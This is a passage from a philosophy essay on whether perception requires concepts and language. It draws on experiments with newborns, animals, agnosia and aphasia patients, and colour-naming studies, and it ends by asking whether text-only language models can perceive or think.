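A critic might still say that the babies and monkeys only react to stimulation, as a thermostat does. Burge's criterion is that a creature perceives when its senses separate the properties of things from changes in its own stimulation. We can use it to check the critic's claim without assuming that perceivers have concepts.

In an experiment published in 1990, Alan Slater, Anne Mattock and Elizabeth Brown showed newborn babies a cube at several distances, so that its image on the retina kept changing size. They then showed the same cube beside one of a different size, placed so that the two made images of the same size. The newborns looked longer at the new cube, so they must have been responding to the cubes' real sizes. Honeybees do something similar with colour. Researchers have trained bees to look for food at a patch of a particular colour and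 then changed the colour of the lighting. The bees still go to the right patch, although it now reflects different light into their eyes.

In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge says that states in the earliest stages of visual processing correlate with features of the environment but can't be accurate or inaccurate. The newborn's perception can be inaccurate, since lenses could make her represent the cube as the wrong size.

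In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge says that many philosophers over-intellectualise perception. He thinks they assume that perceiving a thing as independent of oneself requires the ability to represent what makes this possible, such as the difference between how things are and how they seem. Davidson's claim that any thinker must have the concept of belief is one example. Burge argues that a perceiver's visual system only has to work in accordance with such conditions. A newborn's visual system corrects for distance, but she doesn't need to understand distance or know that this correction is happening, just as someone can speak grammatically without knowing any grammar.

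This is a strong objection to the view that perceivers must understand the difference between appearance and reality. It is less effective against McDowell, who can agree that animals' senses work this way but deny that this gives them what he calls experience.

Block once accepted Burge's criterion and now rejects it. He points out that some mechanisms of colour constancy are in the eye itself, so it isn't clear how much constancy a creature needs in order to perceive. A wine can taste quite different after a sweet dessert, for example, but we still perceive its taste. He also doubts that researchers have measured colour constancy properly. When adults match colours under different lights, they may be matching either the colours of the surfaces or the way the colours look, and their results depend on which task they think they have been given. Nobody has reliably compared babies with adults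 on this.

These objections show that a creature might perceive something without much constancy. Someone who denies that newborns perceive would need to show that a creature could have constancy and fail to perceive, which the objections don't do. For sizes and shapes, Burge's criterion still gives us good reason to count newborns and bees as perceivers.

### Creatures with no concepts at all

Perhaps newborns perceive only because they already have a few concepts. Peacocke argued in 1992 that no creature can perceive without concepts, because any creature that represents the space around it needs at least a simple concept of itself. He thought that to represent a place as really there, a creature must be able to recognise it again later, which requires combining what it sees at different times into a single picture of its surroundings. As it moves, it must also keep track of where it is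 in that picture, which he thought requires a simple version of the concept "I".

José Luis Bermúdez accepted most of this but denied the last step. A rat can learn to find a platform hidden just below the surface of a pool of cloudy water, and will then swim straight to it even from a new starting point. It must be using its own position in relation to the platform and to landmarks round the pool. But it doesn't have to think about itself, and nothing suggests that it could use an idea of itself in other thoughts. Bermúdez called this having a nonconceptual point of view.

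When Peacocke gave up this argument, he accepted that a creature can keep track of places without the concept "I", and he went further than Bermúdez by saying that it needs no representation of itself at all. A map on a phone, for example, can turn as the phone's owner turns without showing the owner. Peacocke's change of view removes his reason for thinking that a creature without concepts can't represent the world, but it doesn't prove that any such creature does.

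Block suggests that the solitary wasp may perceive without concepts. The wasp drags its prey to the edge of its burrow and inspects the burrow before bringing the prey inside. If someone moves the prey a little way off during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it may do this forty times. Nobody has shown that it can learn from the results of its actions, which is one of the simplest forms of learning. It doesn't seem to reason about its prey, but it finds, tracks and stings it.

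Someone who thinks that perception requires concepts could say that a wasp this inflexible doesn't perceive, or that its skill at hunting shows it has the concept of prey. The wasp's mindless repetition suggests that it lacks concepts, but also makes it easier to doubt that it perceives. But if it does have the concept of prey, then having concepts is easy and doesn't require language.

### Seeing without recognising

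People with associative agnosia can see but can't recognise what they see. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described their condition in 1968 as a normal percept stripped of its meaning. If he was right, agnosia seems to separate the contribution of the eyes from that of concepts, which philosophers who follow Kant say is impossible.

The best evidence for Teuber's description is that some patients can copy drawings they don't recognise. In 1971, Alan Rubens and Frank Benson described a patient who made good copies of a pig and a bird, but thought the pig could be a dog or any other animal and the bird could be a tree stump on a beach.

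Martha Farah and other researchers doubt that such patients see normally. The patients often copy drawings slowly, line by line, without seeming to grasp the whole. They usually recognise real objects better than photographs, and photographs better than line drawings, which we wouldn't expect if they had lost only the meanings of things. HJA, a patient of Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch, took about six hours to copy an etching of St Paul's Cathedral. He could see the parts of things but had trouble putting them together.

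Agnosia doesn't help either side much. If Farah is right, the patients don't have the normal percept without meaning that Teuber described. If Teuber is right, they still don't see without concepts. HJA said that a drawing of a carrot had a solid point at the bottom and feathery bits at the other end, and wondered if it was a kind of brush. He took it to be pointed and feathery, and used concepts to describe it. He could also explain what a carrot is when he heard the word. His case shows that someone can see a carrot without recognising it as a carrot, but few defenders of premise 2 would deny that.

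Block thinks colour agnosia provides better evidence. People with this condition often pass the usual tests for colour-blindness but can't name colours or say whether a strawberry in a picture has the right colour. Block discusses a man, formerly a car-paint expert for an insurance company, whose stroke left his colour perception intact but damaged his ability to think about the colours he saw. The man could still say what colour most familiar things are, getting 16 out of 20 right, so he seems to have kept his colour concepts but lost the connection between them and what he sees. His case still counts against the view that seeing a colour always means using a concept of it, though it leaves open whether he could see colours so well if he had never had colour concepts.

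### People who lose their language

Severe aphasia bears more directly on premise 3, because people with it have lost most of their language. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with severe aphasia who couldn't distinguish the meaning of "The man killed the lion" from that of "The lion killed the man". All three could still do arithmetic, including subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters, such as 60 minus 12 and 12 minus 60. In 2016 Evelina Fedorenko and Varley reviewed studies of people with global aphasia, who can hardly speak or understand anything. Some of them could still solve logic problems, work out what another person was thinking and find their way around.

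So adults who can no longer put their reasoning into words can still reason, and it would be very strange to say that they no longer perceive their surroundings. This rules out the view that perceiving requires a working language at the time. But the men had talked for decades before they fell ill, and they may have needed language to acquire their concepts, though not to go on using them. Anyone who accepts McDowell's account of upbringing could say this. Some of the men also still understood many single words. A full assessment therefore also needs the evidence from infants and animals, who have never had a language.

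### An environment and a world

McDowell accepts that animals see things. In *Mind and World*, he borrows Gadamer's contrast between living in an environment and having a world. An animal deals with its environment as a series of problems and opportunities set by its biological needs. A human being can step back from those needs, consider how things are and ask whether there is good reason to think so. The dog sees water that it can drink, while Anna sees that there is a cup on the table and can wonder whose it is. McDowell thinks that Anna has the same sensitivity to her surroundings as the dog, but in a different form because she can reason about them, rather than the dog's sensitivity with concepts added.

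This seems too restrictive as a description of animals and babies. Babies turn away from a colour they have seen too often and look at a new one, although neither will feed or hurt them. Block points out that such boredom and interest, which affect what babies choose to look at, are signs that they consciously perceive colours. It is hard to see what biological need a baby meets by looking longer at a blue square than at a green one, unless it is the need to learn about her surroundings.

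McDowell can accept that a baby is curious and still insist that she doesn't ask whether she has good reason to believe what she sees, which is probably true. But if having a world just means being able to ask such questions, it follows almost immediately that only speakers have a world, and no experiment with monkeys could show otherwise.

So the contrast between an environment and a world doesn't show that the experiments are wrong about perception. It replaces the claim that only language users perceive the world with the claim that only language users can think of the world as something they can be right or wrong about. The second claim may be true, and it is compatible with everything Burge says about newborns and bees.

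McDowell's more ambitious claim is that language transforms human perception, so that Anna and the dog don't see in the same way. Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, denies that human and animal experience differ in kind. In her example, two friends taste the same wine. The one who knows a great deal about wine notices cassis and butterscotch, while the other notices only that it is the best wine she has ever tasted. It isn't obvious whether the wine tastes different to them or whether they only judge it differently. The same doubt applies to Anna and the dog, and the experiments with infants and animals can't resolve it, because they test creatures without language and so don't show how learning a language affects perception. But by McDowell's own account, human beings start life as animals and become thinkers later. A one-year-old who reaches for a cup sees it the way animals do, before she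 has learned to talk about it.

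## How far concepts and words change what people see

McDowell thinks that learning a language transforms human perception. To test this, researchers can compare adults who speak different languages, or check whether hearing a word affects what a person sees a moment later. Finding an influence would not show that perception requires words, but the results do indicate how far words and beliefs affect perception. That matters to anyone who thinks concepts are part of perception from the start.

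### Whorf and Davidson

The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf gave linguistic relativity its best-known form. He wrote in 1940 that people "dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages". His main example was Hopi, a language of Arizona, which he said had no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to what English speakers call time. In 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki published a book of more than 600 pages on the ways Hopi speakers talk about time.

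According to the strong version of linguistic relativity, people's language determines what they can think or perceive. According to the weak version, it only makes some distinctions easier, quicker or more habitual than others. Whorf thought the senses supply a "kaleidoscopic flux of impressions" that the mind organises, mostly by means of language. So although he gave language a great deal of power, he accepted the view, which Kant's heirs reject, that the senses supply something before the mind interprets it.

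Davidson attacked that picture in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). If two peoples had wholly different conceptual schemes, he argued, neither could translate the other's language, so neither would have reason to think the other had a language or a scheme at all. One reply is that a people has a scheme if it has some way of organising the world. Davidson answers that organising requires several things to arrange. We can organise a wardrobe by sorting the shoes and shirts in it, but it makes no sense to organise the wardrobe without touching its contents. A scheme that organised the world would have to sort things like trees and people, and we could start translating from those.

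Another answer is that a scheme fits the facts, or everything people could ever experience. Davidson thinks this just means that its sentences are true. A wholly different scheme would then be a set of mostly true sentences that we could never translate. He doubts that we understand this idea, because our best theory of truth explains truth through sentences we already understand, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

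Davidson also doubted that we can clearly identify smaller differences between conceptual schemes. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We choose the reading that makes better sense of everything else the friend says and does, but often we could explain the remark by either a difference in concepts or a difference in belief.

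The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that people with a permanent mental age of nine couldn't translate much of what adults say. If one of them reasoned like Davidson, he would wrongly conclude that the rest of adult talk expressed no thoughts. This is a good objection to the idea that there are no thoughts we couldn't translate. But these people share many concepts with adults, so the example is a weaker objection to the argument against wholly different conceptual schemes.

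Davidson's argument counts against Whorf's strongest claims, but not against weak relativity. English speakers can easily translate a word that means "light blue", but having a separate word for it might still affect how people see light blue things. We need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Two blues

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Early research on how such differences in vocabulary affect people relied largely on memory tests. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes studies in which people briefly saw a colour and then had to pick it out from a pair. English speakers did better when one colour was green and the other blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, did better when the colours had different names in Berinmo. The psychologist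 Steven Pinker objected that results like these may show only that people remember a colour better if they also remember its name.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed a test that required almost no memory. People saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key as quickly as they could to show which lower square exactly matched the top one. The squares stayed on the screen until they answered. The squares came in 20 shades, from light to dark, and at the end each person sorted the shades into two groups, which showed where that person's boundary lay. The analysis covered 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers.

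Everyone did the task under three conditions. In one they did only the task. In another they also silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, which occupied their inner speech. In the third they also remembered a grid with four black squares, which was about as hard but didn't involve words. The times below are averages in milliseconds for the harder trials, in which the two shades were close together.

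| Other task | Russian speakers, shades with different names | Russian speakers, shades with the same name | English speakers, across their light/dark boundary | English speakers, on one side of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

When they had no second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster at telling two blues apart if the blues had different names in Russian. Remembering a grid pattern made little difference to this advantage, but rehearsing digits removed it. English speakers had no such advantage, although they put the boundary between light and dark blue in almost the same place. When the shades were further apart, the Russian names made no difference to either group's speed.

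Russian speakers might have been quicker on close shades with different names because they were less careful. When they had no other task to do at the same time, they made more mistakes on these shades (13 percent) than on close shades with the same name (7 percent). Winawer and colleagues ran two further analyses and concluded that being less careful didn't explain their findings.

If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed people's vision, rehearsing digits for a few minutes shouldn't have undone the change. Russian speakers seem instead to use the color names while they are deciding. The names might feed back into early stages of vision, or they might affect only the later choice of which key to press. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and only the first would be an effect on seeing. Russian and English speakers both matched the squares correctly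 about 96 percent of the time, so English speakers could see the differences that Russian has words for.

In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (2020), Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes suspected that the advantage came from the colours rather than the words. Dark blues can be harder to tell apart than lighter ones on a light background, even when the shades are equally far apart on a standard scale. The 2007 study had only four trials for each pair of shades and averaged dark and light pairs together. Slow answers to the darkest pairs could have made the same-name trials look slow overall, especially among the Russian speakers, who were slower in general.

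In their first experiment, Martinovic and colleagues gave 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls 40 trials for each pair. The Russian speakers took 734 milliseconds on average and showed no advantage at the boundary between the two blues. The second experiment tested 20 people in Moscow and found no advantage either. Russian speakers switched between the two names more sharply than the controls. But their boundary between the blues moved if they had been seeing mostly dark or mostly light shades, while their boundary between light blue and green did not.

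This seriously challenges the 2007 result but doesn't refute it. The researchers could reproduce only 15 of the original 20 colours, and the Russian speakers in the first experiment had grown up bilingual, mostly in the Baltic states. More importantly, neither experiment repeated the digit task. If dark blues are simply slow to tell apart, it is hard to see why rehearsing digits should remove the difference when remembering a grid doesn't.

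Evidence from other languages is mixed too. Greek also has two words for blue, and Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009) reported that the brains of Greek speakers distinguish light from dark blue faster and more strongly than those of English speakers. According to *Language and Color Perception*, a study of Mongolian and Chinese speakers, Korean speakers have an advantage over English speakers at a colour boundary that English lacks, although Korean and English speakers can detect equally small differences. Some researchers found that category effects were stronger on the right side of the visual field, which sends signals first to the half of the brain that usually handles language, but Martinovic and colleagues list four later studies that failed to replicate this.

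Computer simulations show how words could have such an effect. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* reports on networks modelled on the human brain, some with Russian colour words and some with English ones. The Russian networks' responses to different blues were more distinct than the English networks', with average dissimilarity scores of 11.9 and 7.9, while the two groups' scores for greens were nearly identical. This makes it plausible that learning separate words for two colours can make responses to them more distinct, but it isn't evidence that this happens in people.

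At most, then, having a word for a colour seems to help people respond faster to a difference they can already see. None of the studies found a difference that speakers of one language could see and speakers of another couldn't.

### Hearing a word before seeing a picture

Other experiments test the effect of a single word. In *Making the Invisible Visible* (2010), Lupyan and Spivey asked people whether a letter had flashed on a screen. Hearing the letter's name beforehand helped them detect it, but seeing a preview of the letter didn't.

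In 2013 the psychologists Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward showed people a rapidly changing pattern in one eye and a faint picture in the other, which at first leaves the person aware only of the pattern. People heard a word, such as "zebra", or a burst of noise, and then had to say whether a picture was there. They detected pictures better and answered faster after the matching word than after the wrong one. The researchers measured sensitivity, which takes into account how often people say "yes" when there is no picture, so merely saying "yes" more often after hearing a word wouldn't raise it.

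Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*, repeated the method and extended it to colour words. But Paffen, Sahakian and colleagues (2021), in *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness*, noticed a flaw in both studies. Whenever there was a picture, the word matched it four times out of five, so participants had reason to keep the word in mind and look out for the thing it named. Earlier studies had shown that people become aware sooner of things that match what they are holding in memory. Lupyan and Ward's last experiment avoided this problem by using circles and squares that the words didn't predict. The right word still improved sensitivity, but it no longer made people faster.

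Paffen and colleagues therefore used words that did not predict the colour people would see. Eighteen Dutch speakers heard the word for red, green or blue while a coloured disc slowly became visible to one eye, and they indicated whether the disc was on the left or the right. The word matched the disc's colour in only a third of the trials, but people responded 69 milliseconds sooner, on average, when it did. The effect was similar when the word came half a second after the disc had begun to appear. In a second experiment, people responded faster with matching words than with neutral words, such as the Dutch for "five", and no slower with mismatched words than with neutral ones.

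This is the best evidence here that a word can help something reach awareness. People reported where the disc was, which they couldn't have guessed from a colour word. The word might still have drawn their attention to anything red, even if they had no reason to look for it. The researchers also warn that a shorter delay doesn't show that the word affected unconscious processing. A written word did not have the same effect in an earlier study by some of the same team.

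These findings don't show that words are necessary for seeing. People still became aware of the disc after hearing the wrong word, only slightly later, and hearing "zebra" can help only someone who already knows what zebras look like. The effect may not even require human language. Paffen and colleagues mention an experiment by Toshitaka Suzuki in which Japanese tits became quicker to notice snake-like objects after hearing other birds' alarm calls. If a call can prepare a bird to see a snake, a signal can sharpen the perception of an animal that has no language in the sense premise 3 requires.

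### Is it seeing that changes?

Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that the systems that process what we see and hear are "informationally encapsulated", meaning that they can use only their own limited store of information and not the person's other beliefs. His main example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Fodor thought there was a good reason for this design. An animal that saw only what it expected would be slow to notice a panther, and a visual system that drew on everything the animal believed would be slow whatever the animal expected.

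Fodor's view that perception is closed to beliefs still allows it to rely on assumptions. For instance, a visual system may process images as if light comes from above, whatever the person believes about the lamps in the room. Fodor also thought that vision might deliver simple categories, such as *dog*. So even if he is right, perception could still involve concepts, and premise 2 could still be true. But he denies the sort of influence that Hanson claimed when he said that Kepler and Tycho see different things at dawn.

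By 2016 psychologists had published well over a hundred studies that seemed to show beliefs, wishes, moods or words changing what people see. In "Cognition Does Not Affect Perception", Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that none of the studies had shown this, and listed six common mistakes.

A change in judgment can be mistaken for a change in perception. People say a target is further away if they have just thrown a heavy ball at it than if they have thrown a light one. In 2009, Adam Woods and colleagues asked some throwers how far away the target looked, and others how far away they felt it was, taking into account more than its appearance. The ball's weight affected only the second group's answers.

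Participants may also guess what the experimenter wants. People wearing a heavy backpack give higher estimates of how steep a hill is. But when Frank Durgin and colleagues told some participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, their estimates were no higher than those of people without a backpack.

Some apparent effects of concepts and words on perception may come from the stimuli themselves. In a 2006 study, people judged a Black face to be darker than a White face although the two were equally bright on average. Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces until many viewers no longer noticed any difference in race, and these viewers still judged the Black face to be darker. So the pattern of light and dark in the pictures, rather than beliefs about race, may explain the result. Martinovic and colleagues also explain the Russian blues result by properties of the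 stimuli.

Some reported effects of thought on perception persist even in tests where a real change in perception would cancel out. Distorted eyesight can't explain El Greco's elongated figures, as art historians once suggested, because eyesight that stretched everything he saw would have stretched his canvas too. He would still have had to paint normal proportions for the painting to match the model. In one study, people who had just recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker. The effect remained when Firestone and Scholl had people rate the room by choosing a grey patch. If guilt made everything look darker, it would have darkened the patches too and the effect should have disappeared, so guilt must have affected something other than how the room looked.

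Memory can produce similar results. When words flash by too quickly to read easily, people recognise words about morality more often than other words. Firestone and Scholl found the same advantage for words about clothes, such as "pyjamas". They concluded that related words prime one another in memory, so the result is not evidence of anything special about seeing moral things.

Their sixth point, about attention, has proved the most controversial. They accept that people see different things depending on what they attend to, but compare this with moving one's eyes. If Anna decides to look left, her decision changes what she sees, but not how her vision works. Lupyan replied that attention is one of the means by which knowledge affects perception, so showing that an effect works through attention doesn't rule out an effect of knowledge on perception. Block pointed out that people can also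 attend to a feature, such as redness, wherever it appears in view, whereas no eye movement could pick out all the red things at once. He still thinks that seeing and thinking are different in kind, and that they remain so even when one influences the other.

Lupyan and Block seem right that some effects of attention are effects on perception. But this dispute matters little for premise 2, because a word can draw attention to red things only if the person's visual system already distinguishes them from other things. Firestone and Scholl also can show only that the studies they examined are weak, not that beliefs never change how things look. One of the stronger candidates for such an effect is a 2006 finding that people asked to adjust a picture of a banana until it is grey make it slightly blue, as though compensating for a yellow they expect. J. J. Valenti and Firestone tested this in 2019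 by asking people which of three objects was the odd colour out, and the choices didn't fit the idea that a grey banana looks yellow.

### Pine trees

If knowledge doesn't change how things look in a moment, it might do so over months. Susanna Siegel, an American philosopher, asks us to imagine someone who knows nothing about trees and takes a job cutting down all the pines in a wood. Suppose it is Anna. At first someone has to show her which trees are pines, but after some weeks the pines stand out as soon as she looks. Siegel argues from this change in four steps:

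1. Anna's experience as a whole is different from what it was at first.
2. The best explanation is that her visual experience is different, and not just her thoughts or feelings.
3. If her visual experience feels different, it presents something different.
4. What it now presents, and didn't before, is that some of the trees are pines.

Siegel concludes that people can see what kind of thing an object is, as well as low-level features such as its colour, shape and movement. Philosophers who disagree think that we see only the low-level features and identify the kind in thought.

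One might object that Anna now simply judges at once that a tree is a pine. Siegel replies that if someone told her the wood was an elaborate hologram, she would stop judging that there were pines, but the scene would look the same. Sacchi (2025), in *Against the Conceptualist Argument against Sensory Liberalism*, points out that this reply rules out only explanations that appeal to beliefs, since Anna could use the concept *pine* without believing that anything is one.

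Weiskopf's *Observational concepts* describes how this might work. On his account, seeing a tree as a pine links a perceptual representation of the tree to the concept of a pine, but stops short of judging that the tree is a pine. The link has to be more than an association, because someone who always thinks of spring on seeing lilacs doesn't see the lilacs as spring. Weiskopf thinks the perceptual representation can exist without any concept, so his account supports premise 2 only for recognition.

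Attention raises another problem for Siegel's argument. Anna has probably learned to look at the needles and bark rather than the tree as a whole. If so, she sees different shapes and colours than before, and step 4 doesn't follow. Sacchi assumes that we see kinds and asks whether seeing them takes concepts.

Michelle Montague argues that nobody can see a tree as a pine without recognising it as the same kind of thing again, and that this requires a concept. She also holds that using a concept feels different from sensing, so seeing a pine is partly an experience of thinking. Sacchi replies that judging that something is the same again requires concepts, but that Montague gives no argument that recognising it by sight involves such a judgment. Sacchi suggests that experience presents a pine as a pattern in how its simpler features, such as the colour of the needles and the shape of the trunk,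 vary together. She draws on Daniel Burnston, who extends the idea of a colour space, in which shades are arranged by hue, saturation and brightness, to include more complex patterns. On this view, Anna's visual experience gains structure as she learns but remains purely sensory.

Berger and Rosenthal agree that we see kinds but think that sensory patterns aren't enough. They explain sensory qualities by the distinctions they let a perceiver make, so the mental quality of a certain red is whatever lets someone tell that red from other colours. Seeing a dog as a dog adds the same concept we use in thinking about dogs. Otherwise, they argue, we couldn't explain the difference between seeing a dog and seeing a dog mannequin, since both might involve the same cluster of shapes and colours. Dogs also look so different from one another that no single cluster would cover them all.

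Berger and Rosenthal's theory explains why perception usually resists correction. If a pile of laundry in a dark corner looks like a horse to Anna, it may still look like one after she remembers that she has no horse. They say this is because the shapes and colours she senses keep supporting the concept of a horse. They also expect beliefs to change what kind of thing a person sees an object as more often than its apparent colour or shape. For example, someone who has just been thinking about phones might briefly see his wallet as his phone.

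The mannequin isn't a decisive case against Sacchi, however. A good enough mannequin looks exactly like a dog, even to someone who knows what it is, so the difference between the two cases may lie in what the person thinks, as it does when Anna learns that her wood is a hologram. The variety of dogs is a better objection, because a sensory pattern that covered both a Great Dane and a Chihuahua, but no cats, would have to be very abstract. Whether it would count as a concept depends on whether Anna could also use it to think about dogs she can't see.

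Sacchi's account also makes it easier to understand how Anna learned. Like Peacocke's girl with the pyramids, she could have formed the concept from the way the pines looked. If she needed the concept for them to look that way, she must have got it by some other route, perhaps from the person who pointed out the pines. But learning to recognise trees doesn't require a teacher who talks. In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained pigeons to peck when a photograph contained a tree, and the birds could then sort photographs they had never seen. They may have relied on a few simple features, and they can't tell us whether trees now look different to them. But if learning to recognise trees changed how the wood looked to Anna, it could have done the same for the pigeons, who had no word for a tree.

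## Whether a language model trained only on text perceives anything

The pigeons could sort photographs of trees without having a word for one, whereas a language model trained only on text uses the word "tree" fluently but has never received a picture of one. Many chatbots now also take images, but the text-only model is the cleaner test of what words can do by themselves, because all its information about the world came from text, most of it written by people.

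### What the model receives

A computer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed, numbered list. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network replaces each token with a long row of numbers, called a vector, and recalculates the vectors layer by layer so that each comes to reflect the words around it. In "Anna washed the cup because it was dirty", the vector for "it" takes in information from the vector for "cup". The network then assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

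During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and slightly changes the numbers that govern the network's calculations. It repeats this on a collection of text that often contains trillions of words. To turn the network into a chatbot, engineers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

Millière and Buckner argue that the task that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system can do, so it is a fallacy to conclude that a model trained to predict tokens can't do anything more interesting. For example, language models can correctly follow phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from one model's inner states, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects. So it had come to use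 a feature of grammar that nobody had programmed into it. But grammar is a feature of text, so this result doesn't show that the model perceives things outside text, such as cups.

### Concepts without senses

Kant held that knowledge of an object requires both intuitions and concepts. If he was right, a model trained only on text seems to lack the intuitions, which people get through their senses. Even if we grant that it has the concept of a cup, no cup has affected it in the way that gives a person an intuition, so its thoughts about cups would be what Kant called empty.

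A defender of the model might answer that typed words do affect it, and that they arrive in order, much as Kant thought we sense everything in time. But the order of words needn't match the order of events. "The ship is in the harbour, but an hour ago it was upstream" gives the later position first. Kant's viewer had to work out from her own changing views that the ship had moved, while a reader of the sentence learns this from somebody who already has.

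In *Fellow Cognizants?*, a talk about language models and Kant, Ranaee (2025) is more cautious. He accepts that knowledge of objects requires both sensibility and understanding. But he concludes that a strict Kantian should remain agnostic about language models, because we have no access to what their experience is like, if they have any, or to how they process language internally. This is a better reason to be agnostic about their understanding than about their senses, because we know that a text-only model receives nothing but text.

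Ranaee also considers reading Kant's categories as concepts about language rather than as pure concepts of objects. Sellars treated talk of properties similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a statement about triangularity is really about how to use words like "triangle". If having the category of substance is just a matter of using nouns and adjectives in the right pattern, a language model might have it. Ranaee thinks this reading lets us credit models with knowledge of objects. But it seems to help only with the understanding, and Kant's requirement of senses would remain.

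Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, uses Kant to defend a much more favourable view. She argues that language models perform their own kind of synthesis, combining many representations into a unity. For Kant, this unity depends on a subject who can say "I think", but Fazi says that a model's unity belongs to a structure and requires no self. The vectors for words and the relations between them form a coherent whole, which she calls "a world within". She accepts that the model has no direct access to the external world and reserves judgment on whether it understands anything.

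Drawing on Davidson, Shane Denson objects in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that we shouldn't say that models have worlds separate from ours. In an example that Fazi reports, we say a chatbot has made an error when it makes up a fact. Denson thinks we could say this only if we took its sentences to be about the world we share with it. Fazi replies that the error exists only for human readers, and that for the model an output is true as long as it fits the model's own representations.

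That reply weakens Fazi's comparison with Kant, who thought synthesis went beyond association because it let people make claims about objects. If a model's outputs can't be wrong about anything outside it, the model seems only to associate. Such a model also fails the condition in premise 1, because a system that can't be wrong about a cup doesn't take the cup to be one way rather than another. Denson's view avoids this problem because it allows the model's sentences to be false. But that doesn't show that the model perceives, since a letter can also contain false sentences and letters don't perceive.

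### Moves from words to words

In a 1954 paper on language games, Sellars distinguished moves within a language from moves into and out of it. Anna enters language when she looks at the cup and says "That's red". She leaves it when she says she will wash the cup and then does. In between, she moves from words to words, as when she infers "The street will be wet" from "It is raining". A text-only model only moves from words to words, so on Sellars's account it can't make an observation.

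Sellars also required observers to know that their reports are reliable in normal light. A chatbot can explain this requirement well, but it makes no observation reports of its own.

A further question is whether someone could understand the word "red" without ever entering language in this way. Brandom separates several versions of the view that a word gets its meaning from its role in inference. In the most extreme, "hyper-inferentialism", only inferences from sentence to sentence count. Brandom holds "strong inferentialism", which also counts the circumstances in which it is right to use a word, including perceptual ones. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think inferentialism explains a good deal about language models, which learn that an apple is a fruit from patterns of use, not from a stated rule. But they acknowledge that a text-only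 model may fit hyper-inferentialism and not Brandom's view. If so, the model's grasp of "red" is incomplete by Brandom's standard, as the parrot's was.

*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* (2025) argues that a model by itself only manipulates symbols, but that a chatbot and the people it talks with, who live in the world, can together correct misunderstandings and settle what their words mean. This plausibly explains how a chatbot's words become useful to the person it is talking to. It doesn't give the model a way into language in Sellars's sense, because he counted responses to other people's words as moves within language. If Anna types that there is a red cup on the table, the model can draw conclusions from her observation, but it hasn't observed anything.

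### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could come to mean anything, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn a first language from only a dictionary would be led from words to other words, but never to a thing. Harnad thought that symbols have meaning only if the senses connect them with the world, so the symbol for red must have some link to seeing red. A text-only model seems to have exactly this problem. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn what the language means.

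Millière and Buckner describe two main replies. One starts from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's theory that a word can refer to a thing through a chain of earlier uses leading back to it. Somebody who has picked up the name "Aristotle" can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, because the model learned them from people whose words already referred. But Kripke required a speaker to intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference.

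Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply instead that reference isn't essential to meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" means something although none exist, and we understand it through its relations to other ideas. Text contains much evidence about such relations. The argument is more convincing for "justice" than for "red". Ned Block, who developed a theory of this kind, counted a concept's links with what a creature senses and does among the relations that give it meaning. A text-only model has no obvious equivalent of those links.

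If one of these replies succeeds, it would show that the model's word "cup" means what ours does. It wouldn't show that the model perceives cups, because a word can refer to something its user doesn't perceive, as our word "Aristotle" does.

### Can there be thought without senses?

Many critics of language models go further and deny that a system without senses can think at all. Their argument is separate from the three-premise argument about perception, and the philosopher David Chalmers sets it out as follows.

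1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) mainly argues against step 2. Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to one, a man created floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be aware that he existed. But this man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so Chalmers imagines an AI system that has no inputs and thinks only about arithmetic, perhaps proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He finds no contradiction in this, and holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless we find a reason it isn't.

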